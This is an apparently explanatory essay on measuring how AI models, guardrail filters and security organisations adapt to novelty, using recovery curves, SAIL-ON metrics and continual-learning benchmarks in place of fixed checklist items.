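# Measuring How AI Systems and Security Processes Adapt, in Place of Fixed Checklist Items

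## What a checklist item measures and what it leaves out

People who assess AI systems, or computer security in general, mostly work from checklists of controls an organisation should have or tests a system should pass, and they mark each item as met or not met. To measure adaptation, a tester instead puts something unfamiliar in front of the system, or waits for it to turn up, and records how far performance falls, how soon anyone notices and how long recovery takes. Researchers have built such measures for game-playing programs, language models, the filters that guard those models, and security teams.

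A *fixed item* is a test question or checklist requirement that is the same for everyone and that the people being assessed know, or could find out, in advance. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a community-written catalogue for AI applications, contains 191 of them. One requires that "agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule", meaning that the keys an AI agent uses to identify itself must change at set times. An application either meets this requirement or fails it. The questions in published benchmarks, which developers use to compare AI models, are also fixed items.

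### A filter that passes

A checklist might include the item "the chatbot has a filter against malicious requests". Such a filter, often called a guardrail, is typically a second, smaller model that labels each message harmless or harmful. Real lists contain similar items. RAND, the American research organisation, includes "strict input validation" in a table of controls and links it to named threats, including prompt injection (input written to override a model's instructions). FINOS's *Model Input Filtering and Sanitisation*, a control for generative AI services, requires operators to validate untrusted input before it reaches the model and to block or clean the input if they detect malicious patterns.

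The item requires the operator to block only if the filter detects a malicious pattern, so the operator still complies when the filter fails to recognise an attack and lets it through. A stricter drafter could demand a minimum detection rate, but an assessor would have to measure that rate on attacks that somebody had already collected.

A pass shows that a filter exists, was running on the day of the inspection and, if the assessor tried some attacks, stopped those attacks. It doesn't show how the filter would do against a new kind of attack, whether anyone would notice a failure, how long the hole would stay open, or whether the repair would damage something else.

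*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows one such filter through its first months of use. The security company Sangfor put it into production on 30 March 2026. On six public benchmarks it scored between 77 and 94 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a filter misses harmful messages or blocks harmless ones. Live traffic then turned up misinformation about territorial sovereignty, written in ordinary-looking prose, that the filter's training had not covered. The filter scored 21.56 on a test set of this material, and 98.98 after an update. An assessor could have ticked the item above at any point in this period, including while the misinformation was getting through.

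### The recovery curve

*Novelty* here means a change in task, environment or threat for which nobody had prepared the system, so it is relative to the system. On another of Sangfor's test sets, which covers misinformation that could lead to physical harm, the company's first version scored 60.96, while YuFeng-XGuard-8B, a filter from another developer, scored 88.79. Ming and colleagues distinguish familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, such as a dangerous request rewritten in classical Chinese, from unfamiliar harm in a familiar form. This difference considerably affects whether anyone notices.

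*Robustness* is how little a system's performance falls when it meets something new, before it has learned from the experience. *Adaptive capability* is how well, how fast and with what resources a system regains or reaches good performance after meeting something new.

Both can be read from the *recovery curve*, a plot of performance over time in which each stretch measures something different. Performance is level until the novelty arrives, then drops. It stays low while the novelty goes unnoticed and then while people or programs work on a repair. Then it climbs and levels off, perhaps below or above where it started.

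| Part of the curve | Question | Sangfor's filter and the sovereignty misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Level before | How good is the system at what it was built for? | 77 to 94 on six public benchmarks |
| Drop | How much of that survives first contact with the novelty? | Score of 21.56 |
| Time to notice | How long does the failure run before anyone registers it? | Outside the 16 hours below |
| Time to recover | How long does the repair take from then on? | About 16 hours |
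| Final level | Is the repair complete? | Score of 98.98 |

The first row is only a proxy, since the benchmarks and the new test set contain different material. The gap in the third row is more serious. Sangfor's 16 hours don't include the time the misinformation was getting through before staff began working on the failure. They cover two hours for staff to confirm the threat and prepare examples, five to generate training data, three to check it and six to retrain.

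Test environments for learning agents use much the same parts under other names. *NovelGym* (2024) defines the level before, the immediate drop, the time to adapt and the final level. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) calls the drop "resilience" and adds the score after a single further attempt at the task. Recovery is not always complete. In *NovGrid* (2022), an agent needed about 300,000 further steps to settle after a change to its grid world, and it settled at a lower reward than before. None of the four measures in *Efficient Adaptation* covers the time taken to notice the change. That omission is reasonable when the experimenter makes the change and the agent keeps learning anyway, but in security a failure can run for weeks without an alarm, so the time to notice it may be the longest part of the curve.

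### Robust without adapting, and the reverse

A system can score well on one of the two properties and badly on the other. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten freely available filters on prompts from public collections and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell from 56.2% to 49.7%. By the definition above, Granite-Guardian is much more robust, but its small drop is worth little because its accuracy is close to chance on both sets.

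With only 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so Granite-Guardian's fall of 6.5 points may be due to chance. The 57-point fall is far too large for chance to explain, but its cause is less certain. The public prompts may have been in the filter's training data, or Young's prompts, many of them framed as business or research requests, may be harder. Whatever the cause, none of the ten filters learned anything during the test. A frozen filter can be robust, but it has no adaptive capability of its own because repeated attacks do not change it.

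Sangfor's filter is the opposite case, vulnerable at first but repaired within a day once work on it began. Which kind of filter is better depends on the harm. Suppose filter A loses 10 points to a new attack and never recovers, while filter B loses 70 points and is back to normal after 16 hours. B loses 70 × 16 = 1,120 point-hours in total. A reaches the same total after 112 hours, less than five days, and keeps losing. If harm adds up message by message, B is soon the better filter. A is better if one answer in the first 16 hours could do irreversible damage, because B's recovery could come too late.

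A system can also have a mechanism for adapting that never starts. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, a filter that retrains itself when incoming messages look statistically unusual. AdaptiveGuard scored 94.49 on role-play attacks, which do look unusual, but 18.80 on the sovereignty misinformation, because plain prose never triggered its detector and the retraining never began. The comparison comes from the makers of a rival product, but the mechanism is plausible. Adaptive capability therefore has to include noticing failures as well as learning from them. A test that gives the system failures already labelled measures only the learning, which is the easier part.

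### Three things that can adapt

So far, "system" has meant the AI model, the safeguards around it, and the organisation that operates both, which are easy to mix up in a score.

A model can adapt within a single conversation, or over many tasks if the software around it saves notes from earlier ones. Safeguards change when somebody updates them, but they can also become less effective when nobody does. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) explains that after release many more people can look for ways round the safeguards, and those who find one may share it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* lists three kinds of safeguard. System safeguards stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep dangerous users away from it altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the first two effective over time.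 Maintenance depends largely on the organisation, which has to notice problems, decide what to do and make repairs. Some practitioners want to time how quickly it does this. *How do we measure adaptive capability?* (2026), an essay on Korean security rules, proposes such timings as a supplement to the usual question of whether a control exists.

In the Sangfor case, the organisation did most of the adapting, since the filter was frozen between updates. An automated pipeline wrote the training data and retrained the filter, but staff confirmed each threat before a round began. They also took over the one threat in fifteen that the pipeline failed to close, an attack in a language with little training data. A customer who bought the March version without the updates would still have a filter that scores 21.56 on the sovereignty misinformation. A report of adaptive capability therefore means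 little unless it is clear whether the capability belongs to the product or to the organisation that maintains it.

### The case for fixed items

Fixed checklist items are still useful. They are easy to check, a buyer can compare two suppliers' answers to the same question, and a regulator can enforce them without much argument over what they mean. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles for regulating advanced AI, and lists more certainty for developers and easier enforcement as advantages of rules.

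The best evidence that a short checklist can help comes from ordinary computer security. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme built on five areas of technical control. Its basic level is a self-assessment that an outside body verifies. According to *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. The government's current overview page, *Cyber Essentials scheme*, gives the figure as 92%. Neither number comes from an experiment, and organisations that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with, a possibility raised in the evaluation. Even if that explains much of the difference, the rest is a good result for five controls. The scheme also appeared to be the only outside check on security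 for 53% of its users, and users said that a third of their contracts over the previous year had required it.

Checklists are also useful because some of their fixed items are preconditions for adapting at all, which advocates of adaptation measures tend to overlook. OWASP's catalogue, for example, has a chapter on monitoring, logging and anomaly detection. An organisation without logs will be slow to notice a new attack and unable to work out afterwards how long it took to notice.

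### The case against them

Checklist items become less reliable when the people being assessed know them. *Evaluation*, a reference entry by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, describes how scores on AI benchmarks rise quickly after publication because researchers specialise their systems to the benchmark instead of the general task. Eventually the benchmark stops being useful and a harder one replaces it. The entry compares this to teaching to the test and connects it with Goodhart's law, the observation that an indicator stops measuring what it used to once people optimise for it. A fixed checklist item records performance on one mix of questions. The entry distinguishes performance, which changes with the mix, from capability, which belongs to the system and should not change with the mix.

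A related complaint is that the minimum becomes the goal. *Korean Security Governance Is Accelerating in the Wrong Direction*, an earlier essay in the same series, argues that a security team that adds its own controls gains nothing at certification and has more to explain at audit, so a rational team does only what is required. The incentive is plausible but doesn't seem to be universal. In DSIT's survey, 76% of Cyber Essentials users reported taking preventive measures beyond the required ones. That figure is self-reported, and the scheme is voluntary for many users, so the Korean argument may still hold where certification is compulsory and auditors penalise deviation.

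A list covers only the threats its drafters knew, and this objection holds whatever their motives. RAND's table shows the limit by printing the listed threats beside each control, and Cyber Essentials states that it targets the most common attacks from the internet. How much this matters depends on how fast the threats change. Common attacks on office networks have stayed similar enough for five controls to remain useful for years. Attacks on chatbots have changed faster. Sangfor alone had to deal with 15 new threat scenarios between April and June 2026. For regulation, Schuett and colleagues would start mainly with broad principles under close oversight and move towards specific rules over time, because the risks of advanced AI are poorly understood and changing quickly.

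### Where the idea of measuring adaptation came from

The proposal to test adaptation directly is older than today's chatbots. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 workshop paper by Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, observed that a general-purpose system will meet tasks its designers did not foresee, and so has to change after they have finished building it. Yet nearly all proposed tests, from Turing's onwards, measured a system at one moment. The paper called for tests of how fast a system learns, how much it retains, how much old knowledge helps with new tasks and how badly new learning interferes with old. A few years later, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills.

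Bieger and colleagues write P(X, A, K) for the performance of system A, with knowledge K, on task X. A conventional test reports one value of P. To measure adaptivity, the tester lets K grow with training and plots P against the time spent. To measure robustness, the tester trains the system on X, moves it to a different task Y, and plots P against the distance between X and Y. Since no real system withstands everything, they thought it more realistic to ask that a system degrade gracefully, notice that something is wrong, and take sensible action, such as asking for help, before it starts to adapt. They also warned that a drop to zero might mean either that the system has broken or that it has rightly decided to stop and call a human.

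They considered the search for a single standard battery of tests futile and called instead for a *test theory* and a *task theory*, which together would let an evaluator build tasks for a given system and question. The robustness plot depends on the task theory because it needs a measure of the distance between the old task and the new one. In 2016 they described that theory as "yet-to-be-invented". Without such a measure, a tester who sees a 20-point drop cannot tell whether the system is fragile or the new task is very different from the old one.

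## Changing the rules mid-test and measuring the recovery

The most direct way to obtain a recovery curve is to change a task while a system is performing it. The developers train the system on the ordinary task, and the tester then runs a *trial*, a sequence of games, images or other test items. The first items are ordinary, to establish a baseline. The tester then changes the environment without announcing it and leaves the change in place until the trial ends. The tester records the result of each item and when, if ever, the system reports that something is different.

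A single trial yields only a string of wins and losses. To get a recovery curve, the tester runs many trials, resetting the system to its original state before each one and varying when the rules change. The tester then lines up the trials at the moment of change and averages the results.

### SAIL-ON and its hidden changes

Many of the metrics now in use come from SAIL-ON, a programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran from 2019 to 2023. DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), complained that researchers usually invented the novelties on which they tested their own systems. Developers who do this know what the novelties will be, even if they don't build that information into their systems. DARPA therefore had different teams design the agents and the tests. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder,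 Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten teams designed agents, six built the test environments, and a firewall separated the two groups. Each agent also had to work in several environments, including Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition, so a team could not tailor its agent to one of them.

To make sure that the changes were varied, the programme sorted them into eight levels. Holder and colleagues illustrate the final version with chess:

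| Level | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting places |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also costs the player one |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
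| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) points out that a higher level is not necessarily harder to notice or handle. The teams also made easy, medium and hard versions of their changes, though establishing that two changes are equally difficult is a separate problem.

One of the test environments was the board game Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that looks one move ahead and estimates the value of each resulting position from quantities such as the current rents and the odds of the dice. It updates these quantities when its observations differ from its predictions. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three simple opponents, and at some point one rule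 changed for the rest of the trial. The change might affect the rent on a hotel, the order of the properties on the board or the number of properties in a set. The evaluators did not tell the agent's developers what they would change or when.

Before any change, the agent won 76.5% of its games. After hard changes to the board layout and colour sets, it detected the change in only 32% of trials but won 81.6% of its games. After hard changes that introduced new classes of property or action, it detected the change in 48% of trials, twice the rate of the next best team, but won only 28.9% of its games, while a rival won 43.2%. An agent can therefore cope well with changes it rarely detects and badly with changes it detects more often. The agent recalculates its position from the current board at every move, which is probably why it could play well under a new layout it had never reported.

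Across the programme, Holder and colleagues likewise found that performance after a change did not depend directly on accurate detection, and that identifying the type of change did little to help agents adapt. Failing without reporting anything hardly matters for a game-playing program, but it is a much bigger problem where people have to make the repair, as with Sangfor's filter.

### The metrics

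Three of the metrics measure how well the agent notices a change. The first is the share of all trials that are *correctly detected*, meaning that the agent reports a change after it has happened and raises no alarm before it. The second is the share of all trials with at least one false alarm. The third is the detection delay, which is the average number of items between the change and the report, calculated only from correctly detected trials.

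The main metric for coping is *novelty reaction performance*, or NRP:

NRP = agent's performance after the change ÷ baseline agent's performance before the change

The baseline agent is a strong conventional player with no mechanism for handling novelty. Testers divide by its score rather than the tested agent's own earlier score, because otherwise an agent that won 20% of its games both before and after the change would get a perfect 1.00. The drawback is that an agent that was already better than the baseline can score above 1 without having recovered.

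A second ratio, *performance task improvement* or PTI, compares the two agents after the change only:

PTI = agent's performance after ÷ (agent's performance after + baseline's performance after)

A score of 0.5 means the agent did no better than a player that cannot adapt. PTI is useful when a change makes the game easier, because the baseline benefits too. In the Monopoly study, the agent's win rate rose to 94.4% after one group of changes, which would look like highly successful adaptation if measured by NRP.

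Testers can compute either ratio over all items after the change, or over the first or last tenth of them, but the versions are not interchangeable. DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics*, the documentation of the programme's testing software, defines NRP using only the last 100 items. It defines the final version of PTI as the ratio of the two agents' scores, whereas Holder and colleagues define it as a fraction between 0 and 1.

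Other test environments add measures taken directly from the curve. The *final level* is the success rate over the last stretch of the trial, and the *time to adapt* is the number of items or steps until performance settles. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) also uses the *area under the success curve*, which is the average success rate after the change. It equals (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n, where pᵢ is the share of trials in which the agent passes the i-th item after the change and n is the number of such items.

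### A worked example

Suppose agent A wins 80% of its games before a rule change. It then wins 30% of the next 40 games while it works out the new rule, and 70% of the remaining 60. Agent B also wins 80% at first and falls only to 60% after the change, but it never improves or reports anything. The baseline agent wins 60% before the change and 20% after it.

A's area under the curve is (40 × 0.30 + 60 × 0.70) ÷ 100 = 0.54. Its overall NRP is 0.54 ÷ 0.60 = 0.90, and its overall PTI is 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.20) = 0.73. For detection, suppose the tester runs ten trials. In two, A raises a false alarm before the change. In one, it reports nothing, and in the other seven, it reports the change after an average of 12 games. The share of correctly detected trials is 70%, and the average detection delay is 12 games.

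| Metric | Agent A | Agent B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate drop | 50 points | 20 points | B |
| Time until performance settles | 40 games | 0 games | B |
| Area under the success curve | 0.54 | 0.60 | B |
| NRP, all games after the change | 0.90 | 1.00 | B |
| NRP, last 10 games | 1.17 | 1.00 | A |
| PTI, all games after the change | 0.73 | 0.75 | B |
| PTI, last 10 games | 0.78 | 0.75 | A |
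| Final level | 70% | 60% | A |
| Correctly detected trials | 70% | 0% | A |
| Detection delay | 12 games | none to measure | |

B scores better than A on five of the ten rows although it has learned nothing. It gets a perfect time to adapt because its performance settles immediately. A's final NRP of 1.17 is also misleading, because A is still 10 points below its own former level. If PTI were a plain ratio, A's final value would be 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5 instead of 0.78.

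Which agent has the larger area also depends on when the tester stops. Over n games after the change (for n above 40), A wins 12 + 0.70 × (n − 40) games on average and B wins 0.60 × n. These are equal at n = 160, so B has the larger area in a shorter trial and A does in a longer one. Neither result is wrong, but a tester who reports only the area has in effect decided how long the new conditions will last. I would therefore want at least the drop, the time to adapt and the final level reported separately, along with the detection figures.

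### How other test environments differ

*NovGrid*, *NovelGym* and NovPhy follow the same plan but measure different parts of the curve. *NovGrid* has no detection metrics, and measures the drop against an agent that moves at random. In its demonstration, an agent learned to open a door with one of two keys, and then only the other key worked. The trained agent scored 0.05 right after the change, barely above the random agent's zero, and 0.22 after one further attempt. Comparing the agent with random play shows whether any of its old skill is still useful, which a drop in points alone does not.

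*NovelGym*, a grid world in which agents gather materials to craft a pogo stick, distinguishes changes that hinder the agent, help it or make no difference. In one test, which changed how close an agent had to stand to a trader, two agents ranked differently depending on the metric. The success rate of an agent that combined planning with learning fell 45 percentage points, while that of an agent that learned only by trial and error fell 96. The first agent also adapted in less than half the steps (about 103,000 against 227,000), but the second reached a slightly higher final success rate, 99% against 95%.

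A different weakness appeared when the testers made a helpful change, adding a chest that contained all the materials. The planning agents start learning only when one of their actions fails, and none did, so they never looked for the shortcut. *NovelGym* leaves their scores for this change blank because it does not count the change as a novelty for them. That follows from its definition of novelty, but it also means that an agent can avoid a bad score by not noticing an opportunity.

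NovPhy uses Angry Birds, in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs. It applies eight changes, one for each SAIL-ON level, to five physical situations such as rolling and falling. Its delay includes the item on which the agent reports the change, so agent A's delay of 12 would be 13 here. Some agents must notice the change themselves, while the tester tells others when it happens. SAIL-ON's documentation lists the same two conditions. Running one agent in both would show how much of its loss comes from noticing late and how much from learning slowly.

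NovPhy also tested 47 people. They correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, usually on the first altered level, and passed more than 80% of the later levels in most situations. Two learning agents did better than people on one type of change, in which wooden balls became magnetic, but the agents had 40 altered levels to learn from and the people had four.

### A test of language models

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, October 2026) applies this design to current language models. Each of its 256 episodes gives the model a job, such as scheduling factory production. Each case is described by eight numbers, and the model chooses one of four actions. A hidden rule, which uses only three of the eight numbers, determines the value of each action. Before each batch of cases, the model may run *probes*, made-up cases for which it learns the value of every action. An episode has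 12 batches of eight cases. After batch five, six or seven, the rule changes without notice. A different number replaces one of the three, and another of the three reverses its effect.

The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for nearly optimal actions. It is (p − b) ÷ (1 − b), where p is the average value of the model's choices on a scale from worst to best action and b is the same average for random choices. Random play scores 0% and perfect play scores 100%. To measure *change recognition*, the researchers ask the model which numbers matter and in which direction, once just before the change and once at the end. They then compare how its answers changed with the true changes.

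| Model | Calibrated accuracy (%) | Change recognition (%) | Accuracy gain with no rule change (points) | Accuracy gain with past cases kept (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | 63.7 | not run | not run |
| GPT-6-Sol | 61.9 | 47.6 | +0.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 44.5 | +14.7 | +17.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 25.9 | +12.9 | −3.9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 35.1 | 10.0 | +6.1 | +16.4 |
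| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 10.3 | +2.2 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 13.8 | +0.1 | +15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 6.3 | +0.6 | +5.7 |

The recovery curves are more informative than the overall accuracy. Six models had learned enough before the change for their accuracy to fall meaningfully, and it fell by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch afterward. None had fully recovered by the last two batches, when they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level. They had only 40 to 56 cases to recover in, so the test can't show whether they would have recovered fully with more.

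Removing the rule change raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average across the seven models that ran this version, but the gains varied widely. The weakest models gained almost nothing because they had barely learned the first rule. GPT-6-Sol also gained almost nothing. Wang and colleagues think it was already near its ceiling, but it also ran 99 probes per episode when the rule changed and only 57 when it didn't, so the extra probes may have recovered some of the accuracy lost to the rule change.

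The last column shows the effect of keeping old evidence. In the standard version, the software deletes finished cases and the model's choices from its context, leaving only the scores and the model's own probes. Keeping the cases raised accuracy by 10.3 points on average, about twice the effect of removing the rule change. (The main text gives 9.4 and 6.2 for these two effects because it leaves out one model.) Making the models run more probes did not help, probably because they choose uninformative ones, though the researchers did not measure this directly. Part of the 10-point gain also arises because the test deletes a record that a real operator might well keep. However, Qwen3.8-27B did worse with the past cases in view and almost stopped rechecking its earlier probes.

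In 36% of episodes, the models' answers before and after the change were identical. In one episode, GPT-6-Sol had learned that a rising production rate called for weaker intervention, and the change reversed this. The model ran two probes that differed only in the production rate, and the results indicated that a rising rate now called for stronger intervention. It kept the old rule anyway and soon afterwards chose the worst available action for a case.

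Change recognition scores depend on whether a model had learned the old rule as well as whether it noticed the change, because a model that never knew the old rule can't correctly say how the new one differs. Even Gemini-3.8-Flash had identified exactly the right three numbers in only 44% of episodes before the change. The test also did not include OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, so the scores don't show the best that models could do in late 2026.

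### Weak points of the design

A detection delay means little without the false-alarm rate, because any detector trades one against the other. Suppose agent A reports a change whenever it loses three games in a row. At an 80% win rate, it would raise a false alarm in about 27% of trials with 50 ordinary games. After its win rate fell to 30%, it would take about six games to report the change. If it waits for five straight losses instead, false alarms fall to about 1% of trials, but the delay grows to 16 or 17 games.

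The average detection delay also means little without the share of trials in which the change was detected. In NovPhy, a program called Pig Shooter had the shortest average delay, about five levels, but correctly detected the change in only about 15% of trials. Datalab had the highest detection rate, 45%, with a delay of about eight levels. Because the average covers only successful detections, an agent that misses every difficult change can look fast. *AdaExploreBench* scores change recognition only in episodes where the rule really changes, so it can't show how often a model would detect a change that hadn't happened.

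A system can also score well by predicting when the change will come. NovPhy's trials for programs start with between 1 and 40 ordinary levels, followed by 40 altered ones. An agent that ignored the game and always reported a change on level 41 would correctly detect the change in every trial. If the number of ordinary levels is spread evenly, its average delay would be 20.5 levels. In *AdaExploreBench*, the rule always changes after batch five, six or seven, and a model could learn when to start checking from the 1,000 training episodes provided, which come from the same generator. Including trials with no change would expose both strategies.

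Letting the rule change come at any point in the trial, as in Monopoly, makes its timing harder to guess but affects the scores. Agent A wins half of the remaining games on average if the rule changes with 80 to go, but only 30% if it changes with 30 to go, because the trial ends before it has recovered. Two agents' averages are therefore comparable only if their changes came at similar points. Using a fixed number of items after the change, as in NovPhy, avoids this problem.

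The novelties in these tests may also not resemble anything an agent would meet outside them. NovPhy's designers made sure that the old solution never works on an altered level, so an agent can't succeed without adapting. Gamage and colleagues acknowledge that this makes detection trivial, since an agent need only notice that its usual shot has stopped working. A change can also be too slight to matter. Chadwick and colleagues describe an "easy" change that draws an enemy missile's range from a bell curve centred on 50 km. For an agent that already expects ranges of up to 50 km, about half of the draws would contain nothing new.

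An artificial change can also test the wrong thing. When NovPhy moved the slingshot to the right-hand side of the screen, every program scored zero, while people passed 97% of the final levels. The learning agents that adapted well elsewhere aimed with a trajectory planner supplied with the test environment, which they could not adjust. Their zero therefore reflects the planner's limits more than their ability to learn. People presumably already had experience throwing things in both directions.

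Hiding the changes from developers solves DARPA's original problem, but it makes the results hard to check. One of the programme's lessons, according to Holder and colleagues, was that peer reviewers could not easily verify results on novelties that remained secret. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not say which rules had changed when their agent's win rate fell to 28.9%, so readers cannot judge whether this was a fair test of adaptation or an odd rule that happened to hurt one style of play.

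## Comparing the same system with and without its experience

A recovery curve can rise even if the system has learned nothing. The later items in a trial may be easier, or the system may have been able to handle them from the start. Repeated tries also inflate the score if the tester keeps only the best result. A system with no memory and a 20% chance of solving a puzzle on each try will solve it at least once in six tries 74% of the time (1 − 0.8⁶).

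To estimate the effect of experience, a tester can run the same system twice on the same items. In the *stateful* run, the system keeps everything it has gathered from earlier items, while in the *stateless* run, the tester erases this before each item. The *gain* is the stateful score minus the stateless score. The difficulty of the items and the system's prior ability affect both runs, so the difference in scores should come from experience. If the tester keeps only the best score, the stateless version must get the same total time or number of tries as the stateful one.

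### Five metrics from lifelong learning

An early version of this comparison comes from Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), a DARPA programme that started in 2018 and studied systems that learn one task after another. Baker, New and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, describe its evaluation. Periods of learning alternated with periods of testing, and the tests also covered tasks the system had not yet learned. The evaluators calculated five metrics from the results:

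| Metric | What it compares | Value that means no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later scores on a task, minus the score after first learning it | 0 |
| Forward transfer | Score on a task not yet learned, after learning a different task ÷ before | 1 |
| Backward transfer | Score on a known task, after learning a new task ÷ before | 1 |
| Relative performance | Score on a task ÷ score of a single-task expert with similar training | 1 |
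| Sample efficiency | Level at which the score stops rising and the experience needed to get there, relative to a single-task expert | 1 |

A *single-task expert* is a system trained on only one task. Comparing a lifelong learner with such an expert shows whether learning other tasks helped or hurt the learner's performance on that task.

The two transfer metrics are ratios, so they become very large when the starting score is low. A rise from 1% to 10% gives a forward transfer of 10, while a rise from 50% to 90% gives only 1.8. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a study of language models, subtracts instead. Its forward transfer is the model's accuracy on a task just before training on it, minus the original, untrained model's accuracy on that task.

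A change that improves one L2M metric can worsen another. HRL Laboratories built a driving system with a mechanism to protect old skills from new learning, then reduced the mechanism's strength to a tenth. Relative performance rose from 1.57 to 2.07, but sample efficiency fell from 7.07 to 3.23. Performance maintenance seemed to improve, from −2.73 to 0.26, although this change narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The engineers had expected an improvement because strong protection also preserves skills the system has only partly learned.

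None of the five metrics describes recovery after a drop. Baker and colleagues tried to define one that did, but without success.

### A database that changes halfway

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct use of stateless runs with current language models. Its six tasks are fixing software bugs, mapping radio transmitters, estimating survival from a fictional disease, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. Each task is a sequence of 12 to 120 related problems.

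A task must meet three criteria. Every system must start well below the maximum score because what it needs to learn was not available in training. The problems must share a hidden structure that a system can discover, such as an opponent's betting habits. Earlier problems must also provide feedback that helps with later ones. A series of ordinary benchmark questions would fail these criteria because such questions are usually independent. Two or three experts in its field also reviewed each task.

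In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews without being told how the database is organised. Column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 − (queries used ÷ 15), so an agent that uses three queries gets 0.80. A wrong answer scores 0. An agent that remembers the layout needs fewer queries on later questions.

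After question 20, the database changes. A new column contains updated electronics prices, but the old column is still there. One table gets a new name and loses some rows, and a replacement table appears beside it. An agent that relies on its memory can therefore run a query that produces no error but returns an outdated answer.

A stateless run shows how much of a drop in score comes from harder questions and how much from experience becoming less useful. Suppose the stateful agent averages 0.60 before the change and 0.35 after it, while the stateless agent averages 0.20 throughout. The new questions are no harder for an agent without experience, so the whole 25-point drop comes from experience that has become less useful. If the stateless score had fallen from 0.20 to 0.05, 15 of the 25 points would reflect harder questions. With the unannounced rule changes in the previous section, a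 tester can't separate these two causes without adding a stateless run.

### Gain and normalised gain

Raw gain favours weak systems because they have more room to improve. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide it by the headroom:

normalised gain = (stateful average − stateless average) ÷ (maximum − stateless average)

A normalised gain of 25% means that experience closed a quarter of the distance between the system's stateless score and the maximum. Two systems on the sales forecasting task, where a perfect forecast scores 1, illustrate the effect:

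| | GPT-5.4 with full conversation history | Gemini 3.1 Pro with a notepad |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless average | 0.466 | 0.263 |
| Stateful average | 0.769 | 0.676 |
| Gain | 0.303 | 0.413 |
| Headroom | 0.534 | 0.737 |
| Normalised gain | 57% | 56% |

GPT-5.4 makes better forecasts, Gemini has the larger raw gain, and their normalised gains are almost the same. Someone who needs forecasts should choose GPT-5.4. The gains only indicate how much of each system's performance depends on keeping its experience.

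### Plain history against memory systems

The main result of Asawa and colleagues concerns how a system should store its experience. The simplest method keeps the whole conversation in the model's context. With a notepad, the model writes and updates its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, while ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that compress long conversations. Normalised gains, averaged over the six tasks, were as follows:

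| Model | Full history (%) | Notepad (%) | Other systems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | Claude Code 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | Mem0 20.2, Codex 14.6, ACE 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | not run | not run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | not run | not run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | not run |

No memory system clearly beat plain history, and several did worse, sometimes at a higher price. A full run with ACE cost $62.80, against $18.40 for the same model with plain history. But the paper's conclusion that plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems is a little too strong, because Mem0 matched plain history in gain and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though within the margin of error. The result also applies to fairly short sequences. An agent that works for months will eventually fill its context and have to discard or compress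 something.

Results varied widely between tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full history closed 71% of its headroom in sales forecasting but only 3% in poker. Without the sales task, its average would be 16% instead of 25%. The models date from December 2025 to April 2026, so these figures don't show what the best systems could do by the end of 2026.

### One long run against six short ones

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, tests for the effect of repeated tries. It gives an agent at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, which include scientific analysis, software engineering and mathematical proof. The agent can submit work for scoring many times, and the benchmark's curves plot its best score so far. They can never fall, and they would rise even if the agent were only guessing.

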